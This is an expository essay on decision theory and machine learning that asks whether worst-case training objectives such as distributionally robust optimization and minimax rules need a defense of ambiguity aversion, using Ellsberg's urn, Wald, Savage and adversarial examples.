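# Whether worst-case objectives in machine learning need a defense of ambiguity aversion

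## What worst-case objectives and ambiguity aversion are

A worst-case objective is a criterion for training a machine-learning model. The designer specifies a set of probability distributions that future data might come from, then chooses the model whose expected loss under its own worst distribution is lowest. Ambiguity aversion is a pattern in people's choices. Many people prefer betting at known odds to betting at unknown odds, in ways that no single assignment of probabilities can explain. The two share a formula, which economists call maxmin expected utility and have defended as a theory of rational preference. Critics of the theory argue that a person who follows it can end up accepting bets that together lose money whatever happens, abandoning plans halfway through, or turning down free information. Anyone who trains a model with the same formula has reason to ask whether these criticisms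 also apply to the training.

### Training against a set of distributions

A loss is a number that measures how badly a model did on one example, for instance 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. We write ℓ(θ, z) for the loss of model θ on example z. If examples come from a probability distribution P, the model's expected loss, E_P[ℓ(θ, z)], is its average loss over that distribution. Nobody knows P exactly, so designers usually choose the model with the lowest average loss on the training data, which is called empirical risk minimization (ERM). In doing so, they treat the training sample as if it were P.

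Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) puts a whole set C of distributions, the ambiguity set, in place of the single one. The problem becomes

minimize over θ: max over P in C of E_P[ℓ(θ, z)].

The maximum is inside the minimum, so each model is evaluated on its own worst distribution, which may differ between models. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann's (2024) survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describes two common ways to define the set of distributions. A designer can fix a few features, such as the mean and variance, and include every distribution that has them. Or she can start from a reference distribution, typically the training sample, and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it. If that distance is zero, the set contains only the training sample, and DRO is the same as ERM.

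Suppose a hospital wants a classifier for chest X-rays. Some scans come from a fixed machine in the radiology department and others from a portable machine on the wards, but ninety percent of the training scans are from the fixed machine.

| | Expected loss, fixed | Expected loss, portable | Training average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

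ERM yields Model 1, and DRO over the two distributions yields Model 2. Adding mixtures of the two distributions to the set does not change the DRO result, because a model's expected loss on a mixture lies between its losses on the parts. Let w be the share of portable scans in future use. Model 1 has expected loss 0.10 + 0.40w and Model 2 has 0.20 + 0.10w, so Model 2 has the lower expected loss when w exceeds one third. A hospital that is moving its imaging onto the wards would therefore want Model 2 even if it treated unknown odds no differently from known ones.

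### Acts and the sure-thing principle

Decision theory describes the same kind of choice in different terms. A state is one way the relevant part of the world might turn out. An act is an option described by the outcome it gives in each state. A person who maximizes expected utility assigns a utility to every outcome and a probability to every state, and ranks acts by their probability-weighted average utility.

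The statistician Leonard Savage gave the classic argument in 1954 for why a person should have such probabilities even when nobody has supplied them. If her preferences among acts obey a short list of postulates, she behaves as though she were maximizing expected utility with one particular probability distribution. The postulate that matters here grew out of what Savage called the sure-thing principle. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the later edition of his 1954 book, introduces the principle through a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy now, without knowing. The formal version concerns two acts that have the same outcomes outside some event. Swapping those shared outcomes for other shared outcomes should not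 change which act the person prefers.

Savage offered the postulates as a way to check his own decisions for consistency. He distinguished this use from predicting how people behave, for which he thought the postulates were crude.

### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, set out to describe situations in which many reasonable people do not follow the postulates and do not wish to. The best known uses an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are black. The other sixty are red or yellow, in a proportion that nobody discloses. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays 10. (Ellsberg arranged the colors differently and paid $100, which makes no difference to the argument.)

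| Bet on | Black (30 balls) | Red | Yellow | Lowest expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| black | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| red | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |
| red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 | 6.67 |

People typically prefer the bet on black to the bet on red, and the bet on red or yellow to the bet on black or yellow. In each pair they choose the bet whose chance of winning they know (one third for black, two thirds for red or yellow). Ellsberg proposed this as a thought experiment. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews the laboratory studies that found the same preferences, some with executives and actuaries as subjects. In one study, MacCrimmon and Larsson varied the share of the known color from 0.20 to 0.50, and subjects violated the sure-thing principle most often at 0.33.

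No single probability distribution fits both choices. Preferring black to red implies that black is more probable than red. Preferring red or yellow to black or yellow implies the opposite, since yellow is in both bets. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle. The two bets in each pair pay the same amount on yellow, 0 in the first pair and 10 in the second, so changing that amount should not reverse the preference, but it does.

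Machina and Siniscalchi retell a quick reply from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa. Somebody who makes both choices should prefer a fair coin toss between her two favored bets to a fair coin toss between the two she rejected. But the two tosses are the same gamble, because each wins with probability one half whatever color is drawn from the urn. Raiffa concluded, "Something must give!" In the theory they built to accommodate Ellsberg's subjects, economists gave up the idea that mixing each of two acts with a third never affects their ranking.

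### Maxmin expected utility

Suppose a person considers every distribution for the urn that fits what she has learned, instead of settling on one. Black has probability 1/3, red has some probability λ between 0 and 2/3, and yellow has the rest. Maxmin expected utility values each act by its lowest expected utility over this set. With utility equal to the prize, the bet on black is worth 3.33 under every distribution, while the bet on red is worth 10λ, which falls to 0 if the urn holds no red balls. The bet on red or yellow is worth 6.67 under every distribution, while the bet on black or yellow is worth 10(1 − λ), which falls to 3.33 if all sixty of the other balls are red. Under this rule she prefers black to red, and red or yellow to black or yellow, which are the common choices.

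The set can be narrower. Ellsberg's own rule was milder, with people acting as if bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply. He gave some weight to the expected utility under a best estimate and the rest to the minimum expected utility. Suppose the best estimate is thirty balls of each color and its weight is three quarters. The bet on red is then worth 2.50 and the bet on black or yellow 5.83, still below 3.33 and 6.67. Machina and Siniscalchi point out that this rule is also maxmin expected utility, but with a smaller set. In this example, λ runs only from 1/4 to 5/12.

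The axioms came later, in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a 1986 working paper that became a journal article in 1989. The paper proves that a person ranks acts by the maxmin formula, for some utility function and some closed convex set of distributions, exactly when her preferences satisfy five conditions, three of them routine and two distinctive. The routine conditions are that her ranking is complete and transitive, that it has no sudden jumps, and that she never ranks an act below another that is no better in any state.

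Under certainty independence, a decision maker who prefers act f to act g also prefers a lottery between f and a fixed prize to a lottery, at the same odds, between g and that prize. The older independence axiom extends this requirement to lotteries with any act in place of the fixed prize, and Ellsberg's subjects reject this extension.

Uncertainty aversion means that if she is indifferent between two acts, she likes a lottery between them at least as much as either. The urn shows why she might like it more. Over the full set, the bets on red and on yellow are each worth 0 to her. If she tosses a coin to choose between them, she wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportion of red to yellow, so the toss is worth 3.33. The coin hedges against the unknown proportion. Mixing with a fixed prize provides no such hedge, which is why certainty independence is compatible with uncertainty aversion.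 If full independence also holds, the set shrinks to a single distribution and she is back to expected utility, as Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) note in their survey, *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*.

### One formula, two uses

A trained model is an act. The states are the examples it may meet, and the outcome in each state is its loss there. Let utility be minus the loss. For any model θ,

min over P in C of E_P[−ℓ(θ, z)] = −(max over P in C of E_P[ℓ(θ, z)]),

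because the distribution that makes the average of −ℓ smallest is the one that makes the average of ℓ largest. So the model with the highest minimum expected utility is the model with the lowest maximum expected loss. At the hospital Model 1 is worth −0.50 and Model 2 is worth −0.30, and maxmin expected utility picks Model 2, as DRO did. Gilboa and Schmeidler remarked on the equivalence themselves. They read C either as one person's set of beliefs or as the possible distributions in a statistical problem, and on that statistical reading their axioms yield the minimax rule that Abraham Wald had proposed for statisticians.

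A designer can minimize a worst-case loss without being ambiguity-averse. The theorem connects the formula to a person's whole ranking of acts, but a training run supplies only one choice from one menu. An ambiguity-averse designer would choose Model 2 over Model 1, but so would one who minimizes expected loss and thinks that more than a third of future scans will be portable. Similarly, in the urn example, someone may prefer a bet on black to a bet on red because she suspects that red balls are scarce. Her choice between the other pair of bets is also needed to show that no probability assignment explains her preferences.

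Suppose the hospital must also choose between Models 3 and 4. Model 3 has an expected loss of 0.30 on both machines, while Model 4 has 0.35 on the fixed machine and 0.10 on the portable one. The worst-case objective selects Model 3 because its highest loss is lower. But Model 3 has the lower average loss only if w is below one fifth, and Model 2 had a lower average loss than Model 1 only if w was above one third. A designer who chooses Models 2 and 3 for the same hospital is therefore not minimizing expected loss under any single w.

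She may now be ambiguity-averse, but she need not be. Suppose she is a supplier whose contract sets a ceiling of 0.32 on expected loss for each machine separately. Models 2 and 3 meet it, and Models 1 and 4 do not. She would make the same choice even if unknown odds did not bother her, because the contract requires even the worst machine to stay under the ceiling. This use of the objective is instrumental, meaning that she adopts it because it serves some other goal, not because of what she prefers when the odds are unknown.

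Another difference is that the theorem derives the set C from the person's preferences, whereas in DRO the designer specifies it. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, separate how much ambiguity a decision maker perceives from how she feels about it, since people who perceive the same ambiguity can have different attitudes toward it. A wide set alone could reflect either limited data or the designer's caution.

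### How DRO writers invoke the preference

Much recent writing on DRO does not distinguish the formula from the preference. Van Oosten and Wang describe DRO as rooted in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model. In *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, which deals with decisions made step by step over time, Bäuerle and Glauner (2020) call the worst-case approach "empirically justified" by the Ellsberg paradox. Kuhn and colleagues go furthest, presenting findings from psychology and neuroscience in their abstract as support for the criterion. In their introduction, they cite brain imaging that found more amygdala activity under ambiguity and an experiment in which rhesus macaques avoided ambiguous gambles for juice.

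This is loose as history and weaker still as justification. Kuhn and colleagues themselves credit the founding of DRO to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known, three years before Ellsberg's paper. Evidence that people and macaques avoid unknown odds helps predict what they will do, but by Savage's distinction, such a prediction is not a standard for what they should do. People are also not consistently averse to ambiguity. Among the studies that Machina and Siniscalchi review, Kahn and Sarin found that subjects disliked ambiguity about a small chance of suffering a loss but welcomed it about a small chance of escaping one. Other experimenters found that the aversion shrank substantially when people priced each bet separately instead of comparing two. A designer who justified her objective by human preferences would have to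 train optimistically when a good outcome is unlikely. The evidence does bear on her choice if she is acting for clients who are averse to ambiguity and want that respected, but then the worst-case objective is only as defensible as their preference.

A better argument for ambiguity aversion appeals to rationality rather than to what people happen to like. Gilboa and Marinacci imagine a couple, both 70 and both smokers, who look up their ten-year risk of heart disease on five medical websites. The husband's estimates run from 25% to 53%, the wife's from 11% to 27%. Gilboa and Marinacci argue that it would be arbitrary to pick one of these numbers and make weighty decisions as though it were known, and that it is more rational to admit ignorance. A designer who uses that argument to justify a worst-case objective is defending ambiguity aversion and has to answer its critics, whereas the supplier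 with the contract does not. Which position a designer is in depends on what the objective is for, which can't be determined from the formula alone.

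## Decide whether the criterion ranks procedures or acts

A designer who trains against the worst case may say that she is setting a standard for a method rather than choosing among bets. If she is right, she does not need to answer the critics of ambiguity aversion. Abraham Wald developed this idea in papers from 1939 onward and in his 1950 book, *Statistical Decision Functions*. He ranked procedures, whereas maxmin expected utility ranks acts. A procedure is a rule, fixed before anyone sees the data, that maps every possible dataset to a decision or model.

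### Wald's minimax rule

Suppose the data come from a distribution P. How much a procedure loses depends on which sample happens to turn up, and its average loss over all the samples that P could produce is its risk at P:

R(P, δ) = E[L(P, δ(D))], with the dataset D drawn from P.

Here δ(D) is the decision that procedure δ yields on D, and L(P, d) is the loss from decision d when P is the true distribution. Nobody knows P, so a procedure's risk is a function, with one value for each distribution that might be true. The minimax rule picks the procedure whose largest risk is lowest.

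Wald (1942), in *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, came to this rule after trying two others. He first asked that a procedure be admissible, meaning that no other procedure has a risk at least as low everywhere and lower somewhere. He thought this requirement could scarcely be disputed, but it excludes too little. Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, gives the example of estimating a coin's chance of heads by moving 80% of the way from the observed frequency to one quarter. That is admissible, and so is moving 80% of the way to three quarters. Wald then considered averaging the risk function using a prior, a set of weights that express how strongly the statistician believes in each distribution beforehand. He found this very reasonable for someone who has a prior, but doubted that anyone could meaningfully construct one.

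That left the minimax rule, which Wald also had a positive reason to choose. Under certain conditions the minimax procedure has the same risk at every distribution, so the statistician can state the risk exactly without knowing which distribution is true. Wald compared this to a confidence interval, which has the same chance of covering the unknown quantity whatever its value. He conceded that any definition of the "best" procedure is to some extent arbitrary. His claim in the 1950 book was little stronger. Giocoli's history of the period, *From Wald to Savage* (2011), quotes him as calling the minimax solution "reasonable" when a prior does not exist or is unknown.

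Doubts about priors are a reason to use a rule that doesn't need one, but several rules meet that requirement. Knowing the risk in advance is a reason to choose the worst-case rule in particular, but only if somebody has a use for the number.

### Estimating a coin's bias

Let p be a coin's chance of heads. Someone flips the coin 100 times, sees X heads and has to estimate p. Her loss is the square of her error. The obvious estimate is the sample frequency, X/100. Its risk, or expected loss, is p(1 − p)/100, which is largest for a fair coin, at 0.0025.

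The minimax estimator is (X + √n/2)/(n + √n), or (X + 5)/110 for 100 flips. It amounts to adding ten imaginary flips, five of them heads. Random variation in the flips contributes 100p(1 − p)/110² to its risk, and the pull toward one half contributes (5 − 10p)²/110². The terms containing p cancel when we add the numerators, so the risk is 25/12,100, or about 0.00207, for every value of p.

| Chance of heads | Risk of X/100 | Risk of (X + 5)/110 |
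|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.00207 |
| 0.6 | 0.0024 | 0.00207 |
| 0.7 | 0.0021 | 0.00207 |
| 0.8 | 0.0016 | 0.00207 |
| 0.9 | 0.0009 | 0.00207 |

The sample frequency has the lower risk when p is more than about 0.21 from one half. Using the minimax estimator instead lowers her risk by at most 0.0004 and can raise it by as much as 0.002.

A statistician might instead have a prior, such as Beta(5,5), a hump-shaped distribution centered on one half with a standard deviation of 0.15. After 100 flips, she applies Bayes' rule and reports the mean of her updated distribution, since that minimizes her expected squared error. The mean is (X + 5)/110, which is also the minimax estimator. She uses it because she thinks most coins are roughly fair, and she has no aversion to unknown odds.

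Her prior can also be used to prove that the estimator is minimax. Any rival's largest risk is at least as high as its average risk under Beta(5,5), and that average cannot be below 0.00207, because her estimator has the lowest average under that prior. Statisticians call such a prior least favorable. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Least-favourable distribution*, people who use minimax decisions in practice usually want the safeguard and are not guided by the prior. That may well be true, but a single choice of (X + 5)/110 is compatible with either motive.

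With 400 flips, the minimax estimator is (X + 10)/420, which is the Bayes estimator for a narrower prior, Beta(10,10). A person's opinion of a coin should not narrow because she plans to flip it more often. No single prior can account for her choices at both sample sizes. Hoff notes that many priors lead to the same estimator, but all those that lead to (X + 5)/110 with 100 flips have a variance of 0.023, and all those that lead to (X + 10)/420 with 400 flips have a variance of 0.012. The implied prior also changes with the loss. If she divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that errors about lopsided coins count for more, the sample frequency becomes minimax and the matching prior is flat. Someone who follows the minimax rule from one problem to the next is therefore not minimizing expected loss under any fixed opinion about the coin.

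### Savage's objections

Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and called the rule "ultrapessimistic". He warned that in some cases a person who followed it would act the same way no matter how much evidence she had.

For example, suppose a standard treatment cures 60% of patients. A new one might cure any share from none to all, and doctors can try it on 1,000 people before choosing a treatment for everyone else. Let the loss be the share of later patients who are not cured. A doctor who keeps the standard treatment whatever the trial shows has a risk of 0.4. If she would adopt the new treatment after even one possible trial result, her largest risk is above 0.4, because a treatment that cures 59% has some chance of producing that result. So under the minimax rule, she keeps the standard treatment even if all 1,000 people recover. If she instead adopted the new treatment when more than 600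 recovered, her risk would always stay below 0.403, and it would be zero if the new treatment cured everyone. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, reports that the minimax rule commonly disregards trial data in this way.

Savage attributed the problem to how Wald measured loss. He proposed comparing each act with the best one available in the same state, and the shortfall is now called regret. The doctor who never switches has a regret of 0.4 if the new treatment cures everyone, while the one who switches after 600 recoveries has a regret below 0.003 in every state. In the coin problem, loss and regret are the same because a correct estimate has zero loss whatever p is.

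Minimizing the largest regret instead of the largest loss usually makes a difference in machine learning, since some distributions are harder to predict than others whatever the model. At the hospital, the worst-case objective selected Model 3 (0.30 on both machines) over Model 4 (0.35 on the fixed machine, 0.10 on the portable one). But Model 3's regret is 0.20 on the portable machine, while Model 4's never exceeds 0.05, so a designer who minimized the largest regret would choose Model 4.

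Regret has its own defect, because the ranking of two options can depend on which others are available. Suppose the hospital can have Model 2 (0.20 fixed, 0.30 portable) or Model 4. Their largest regrets are 0.20 and 0.15, so it takes Model 4. Then a vendor adds Model 1 (0.10 fixed, 0.50 portable). The best available loss on the fixed machine drops to 0.10, which raises Model 4's largest regret to 0.25 and leaves Model 2's at 0.20. The hospital switches to Model 2 because a model it would not choose became available. In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff considered this kind of reversal very serious. Manski, who prefers regret, replies that violating an axiom matters only if it lowers welfare, and that no other option beats a unique minimax-regret choice in some states and matches it in the rest. Regret may not always prevent the neglect of evidence either. Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and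 the value of information*, recounts a 1992 argument by Giovanni Parmigiani that regret has the same flaw.

One of the objections to the minimax rule in Savage's 1954 book concerns acts that he called almost sub-minimax. Their largest loss is slightly above the minimax act's, but their loss in most other states is much lower. The sample frequency is such an act when there are many flips. With 10,000 flips, its largest risk is 2% above the minimax estimator's, and its risk is lower unless p is within 0.07 of one half. In the preface to the 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics.

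A defender of a worst-case objective can answer parts of these objections. The coin's extra risk is small in absolute terms, and the doctor's predicament depends on allowing every cure rate from zero to one. But the objections do show that a low worst-case risk can be not worth what is given up to get it, and this remains true if the criterion is called a standard for procedures.

### The case that procedures are different

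Manski has argued since 2000 that economists should return to Wald's framework. His planner lists every state of the world she considers possible and evaluates a method by its average performance over repeated samples in each state. The result describes how the method performs across those states. If she fits a model and acts as though it were true, Manski thinks she should test that practice in every state on her list, including those where the model is wrong.

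The Bayesian statistician James Berger called this perspective "bizarre", since once the data are in, a person should condition on them and forget about samples that never occurred. Manski has two replies. Some decisions, such as how many patients to enroll, come before any data and leave nothing to condition on. And conditioning in Berger's sense requires a credible prior, which many planners lack. (For a planner without a single prior, the best plan before the data and the best choice afterwards can also conflict, which is a separate difficulty.)

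In machine learning, a worst-case criterion can rank models or the procedures that produce them. A DRO training run takes place after the data have arrived and compares models, which are acts, by their expected loss under the worst distribution in the ambiguity set. But "run DRO with this set on whatever data come in" is a procedure, as is "run ERM". A designer can compare these two procedures by their average risk under a prior, their largest regret or their largest risk. If DRO has the lower average risk under her prior, she can use it without being averse to ambiguity, just as the believer in roughly fair coins can use (X + 5)/110. The case is harder if she compares the procedures by their largest risk.

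### The case that they are not

Economists can turn her ranking of procedures back into a ranking of acts. In *The Behavioral Implications of Statistical Decision Theory*, Furtado (2022) treats a risk function as an act whose states are the unknown distributions. The econometrician Jörg Stoye published axioms for minimax and its rivals in a similar setting in 2011. In the coin problem, each possible p is a state. If utility is minus the loss, the act (X + 5)/110 gives an expected utility of −0.00207 in every state, and the act X/100 gives −p(1 − p)/100.

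Furtado proves that a person whose preferences among procedures meet six conditions, including that her ranking is complete and transitive, behaves as if she computes each procedure's risk function and combines its values into one score. If she averages the values under a prior, she maximizes expected utility. If she takes the worst value, she follows maxmin expected utility over every state, which Furtado describes as maximal ambiguity aversion. Hill (2018) illustrates how extreme that is in *Decision under Uncertainty*. A maxmin decision maker who considers the full set of possibilities would rather bet on black from an urn with one black ball in a hundred than from an urn whose mix of black and white she does not know.

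Ellsberg's pattern then reappears among procedures. For example, the procedures "always answer 0" and "always answer 1" for the coin have risks p² and (1 − p)². Each has a maximum risk of 1, so the minimax rule ranks them equally. If we toss a separate fair coin to choose between them, the risk is the average of the two, which never exceeds one half, so the minimax rule ranks the toss strictly above both. No prior can justify this ranking, because under any prior the expected loss of the toss is midway between those of the two procedures and cannot be lower than both. This is the preference for hedging that Gilboa and Schmeidler's axiom of uncertainty aversion describes.

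Saying that the criterion applies to procedures is therefore not enough to defend it. A designer who would rank every pair of procedures by their largest risk has an ambiguity-averse preference in which the states are distributions. Furtado's theorem does not apply to a designer who has ranked only the few procedures she needed to compare for one job, and who may have a prior or be working for a customer.

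### What a practitioner has to claim

Suppose a customer's contract sets a ceiling of 0.0022 on the mean squared error for any coin. The sample frequency exceeds this ceiling, and the minimax estimator, (X + 5)/110, meets it. But (X + 4)/108 also meets it, with a largest risk of 0.00214, and has lower risk than the minimax estimator unless p is within about 0.16 of one half. The contract therefore justifies keeping the largest risk under the ceiling, but not minimizing it. To justify minimizing it, the designer must say who benefits from the last reduction, for example a buyer who pays more for a tighter guarantee.

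Another defense of the minimax rule applies to people who must act together but disagree about the probabilities. Savage gave it in his 1951 review, as Giocoli recounts. The group chooses the act whose largest loss, as judged by any member, is smallest. Every member can be an ordinary maximizer of expected utility, and the worst case is a compromise between their opinions. A designer who uses this defense must be able to say whose opinions the distributions in her set represent. Savage measured the members' losses as regret, so the argument does not automatically carry over to a criterion that uses raw loss.

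Either way, she has to claim that the guarantee or the compromise is worth having for a reason other than the unknown odds, and that she would drop the criterion where that reason is absent. If she had to choose between the two silly procedures and had no guarantee to keep, she should see no special merit in the toss. She cannot say that the worst distribution deserves all the weight because nobody knows how probable it is. That is close to Wald's argument from the missing prior, and it treats unknown odds as in themselves a reason for caution.

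We can test her claim by asking how much she would give up for a lower worst-case loss. In the hospital example, Model 2's worst loss is 0.30, already below the supplier's ceiling of 0.32. Suppose a revised model would lower that to 0.28 but raise the loss on the fixed machine from 0.20 to 0.27, and nothing in the contract rewards the change. If she would switch even though she expects most scans to come from the fixed machine, the contract is not her reason.

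## Ask whether there is a real adversary

A designer can also defend a worst-case objective by pointing to someone who will cause the worst case. Thieves study fraud detectors, and spammers reword their messages until they get past the filter. When people gain from a model's failures, expecting the worst may be an accurate forecast. A designer can act on that forecast without any aversion to unknown odds, but this defense depends on facts about the opponent.

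### Why minimax makes sense against an opponent

Suppose a bank can inspect either card payments or transfers each day, and a thief attacks one of the two. The bank stops any attack on the channel it inspects. A missed attack costs it $3,000 on cards and $6,000 on transfers. The thief gains whatever the bank loses, so the game is zero-sum. The table gives the bank's loss in thousands of dollars.

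| | Thief attacks cards | Thief attacks transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Bank inspects cards | 0 | 6 |
| Bank inspects transfers | 3 | 0 |

If the bank always inspects transfers, the thief can take 3 a day from the cards. The bank does better by randomizing. If it inspects cards with probability p, it loses 3(1 − p) on average to an attack on cards and 6p to an attack on transfers. These losses are equal at p = 1/3, where each is 2. The thief can also guarantee himself an average of 2, whatever the bank inspects, by attacking cards two thirds of the time.

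John von Neumann proved in his 1928 minimax theorem that every finite two-person zero-sum game has such a number, called its value. The bank can keep its expected loss at or below the value whatever the thief does, even if he picks at random. It has reason to settle for this guarantee because a competent thief can keep his expected gain at or above the value, so the bank can't expect to lose less against him.

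We need an assumption about the thief to get advice from the theorem. Hart, Modica and Schmeidler (1994), in *A Neo2 Bayesian Foundation of the Maxmin Value for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games*, point out that von Neumann and Morgenstern's expected-utility axioms do not imply that a player should evaluate games by their value. A short essay, *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games*, supplies the missing assumption, which is that the bank believes the thief will correctly anticipate whatever plan it adopts and respond in his own interest. Then no plan can have an expected loss below 2, because the thief could always use his two-thirds mixture. The minimax plan loses exactly 2, so it is at least as good as any other. In this argument the bank is minimizing its expected loss, given what it believes about the thief. The essay adds that the argument fails with more than two players, or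 when one side's gain is not the other's loss.

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey 1982, reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld 1999) objects that a player should act on her own beliefs about the opponent, and that on this view it hardly matters whether a game is zero-sum. The paper opens with a passage in which von Neumann and Morgenstern decide to treat probability as long-run frequency rather than personal opinion. A bank that accepted that restriction might have no probability for what one particular thief will do tomorrow, but without the restriction it can have one. Suppose the bank thinks that the thief attacks cards 90% of the time, out of habit. Then always inspecting cards has an expected loss of 0.6, while the minimax plan still has an expected loss of 2.

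John Harsanyi replied in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982) that Kadane and Larkey discard important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He thought game theory could help a player form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

Let r be the probability that the thief notices that the bank never inspects transfers and switches to them. If the bank always inspects cards, its expected loss is 0.6(1 − r) + 6r, which exceeds 2 once r is above about 0.26. Kadane and Larkey are right that the bank should decide by its beliefs, and Harsanyi is right that those beliefs should account for the thief's ability to work out what the bank is doing. If an attacker can probe a detector thousands of times, r is probably close to one.

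### Strategic classification

A spammer can send test messages to his own account before he sends the real ones, so in effect he moves after the filter's designer. The order changes what the defender should do. If the bank kept randomizing but the thief could see each morning which channel it was inspecting, he would take 6 on a third of days and 3 on the rest, an average of 4. The bank would do better to inspect transfers every day and lose 3.

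Researchers study this order of moves as strategic classification. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) describes the standard model, in which a decision maker commits to a classifier and each person then changes her features if a better result is worth the cost to her. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) applies the same order to a learner that picks its classifier at random. The learner reveals the drawn classifier before the person responds, and it receives only the altered features, such as the final test scores that applicants submit.

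Suppose a lender wants to accept people whose true credit score is at least 600, and applicants will pay for tricks that raise their scores by up to 50 points. If the cutoff is 600, everyone with a true score of at least 550 gets a loan. If the lender raises the cutoff to 650, exactly the people it wants can qualify, but those with true scores between 600 and 649 have to pay for points they should not need.

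The lender has real opponents here, but its objective is not worst-case. In the standard model, it maximizes expected accuracy after applicants have responded. A worst-case objective that let every score move by 50 points in either direction would also guard against an applicant who lowers her score from 690 to 640 and gets herself rejected. No applicant has a reason to do that, because applicants want loans and the lender's errors are only a side effect.

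### Adversarially altered images

An attacker can often make an image classifier fail by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training prepares a model for this. Let x be an image, y its label and δ a change to the pixels, with no pixel value changing by more than ε. The objective is

minimize over θ: E_P[max over δ of ℓ(θ, (x + δ, y))].

The maximum is inside the average because the attacker sees the model and each image before choosing how to change that image. This is still a worst-case objective, with an ambiguity set that contains every distribution an attacker could produce by altering images from P within the limit. *MLS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems improve machine-learning methods, divides the procedure into an inner attack and an outer training loss. The attack changes each image in several small steps that raise the loss, and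 training then adjusts the model to lower its loss on the altered images.

The usual benchmark is CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, with ε set to 8 on the 255-point brightness scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. The leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy against a standard set of attacks. Its top entry comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for a model that is not on the leaderboard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares robust models with the best ordinary ones to measure the accuracy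 lost through protection.

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model on RobustBench | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Top model on RobustBench | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues' model | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| Best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison | 99.50% | not reported |

Protection seems to lower accuracy on unaltered pictures by about one point compared with the leaderboard's own ordinary model. The top entry is almost six points less accurate than the best ordinary model and makes more than twelve times as many errors. Some of that gap comes from differences in model design. The gap is larger on harder benchmarks. Bunzel finds that the ten most robust models average 13 points below the best ordinary model on ImageNet and 21 points below it on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

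Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many images come from attackers. Suppose the 99.50% model would get every attacked image wrong, as the leaderboard's ordinary model does. Then the top robust model makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the images. A designer who expects more attacks than that can choose the robust model by expected loss alone. Her choice also affects the share of attacks, because attackers have less reason to target a model that resists them, so seeing few attacks after deploying the robust model wouldn't show that she didn't need it.

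The robust figures are also uncertain. No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so a better attack can lower a published score. One leaderboard model fell from 75.28% to 73.10% this way. The limit on pixel changes also only roughly describes what attackers do. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and they estimate that human accuracy would too, because some of the altered pictures no longer match their labels.

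### Nature as an opponent

Many designers who minimize a worst-case loss face no attacker. Their data shift because a hospital buys new scanners or the weather changes. Nature has no payoff and does not respond to anyone's choice, although this situation is commonly described as a game against nature. Hart and colleagues distinguish a neutral nature, which selects states by some possibly unknown probability distribution, from a world in which other decision makers pursue their own goals. They describe an ambiguity-averse person as someone who behaves as if an opponent could partly influence events to her disadvantage. She can behave this way without having an opponent.

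If the thief is replaced by software faults that hit cards or transfers and cost the bank the same amounts, the bank's minimax plan still has an expected loss of 2, however often the faults hit each one. But the bank can now do better. If faults hit cards on 90% of days, always inspecting cards has an expected loss of 0.6, and the faults won't shift to transfers in response. Only the bank's half of the minimax theorem applies to faults, the half that lets it hold its expected loss to 2. The bank therefore needs some other reason to accept a higher expected loss in exchange for that guarantee.

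The hospital's choice of classifier is similar. Model 1 does worst if every scan comes from a portable machine, and Model 4 if every scan comes from the fixed one. For both worst cases to be good forecasts, the hospital would have to switch to portable machines after buying Model 1 and to the fixed machine after buying Model 4.

### Ellsberg's choices as a misplaced habit

Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, suggest that people learn to treat nature as hostile through their dealings with each other. Someone who offers a bet on a horse or a good price on a used car often knows more about the odds than the person he offers it to, or can change them, so it is sensible to be wary. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people carry this wariness into experiments where nobody can manipulate anything, and they credit the game theorist Roger Myerson with an earlier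 version of the idea.

The habit fits the common choices in Ellsberg's urn experiment. Suppose the experimenter could fill the urn after hearing which bet someone wanted. He would leave out the red balls if she bet on red, and the yellow balls if she chose the bet that wins on black or yellow. Each of those bets would be worth only its lowest expected prize, while the bets with known odds would keep their value. An ordinary maximizer of expected utility who believed the experimenter could do this would make the common choices. If nobody can tamper with the urn, Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the same choices as a mistake.

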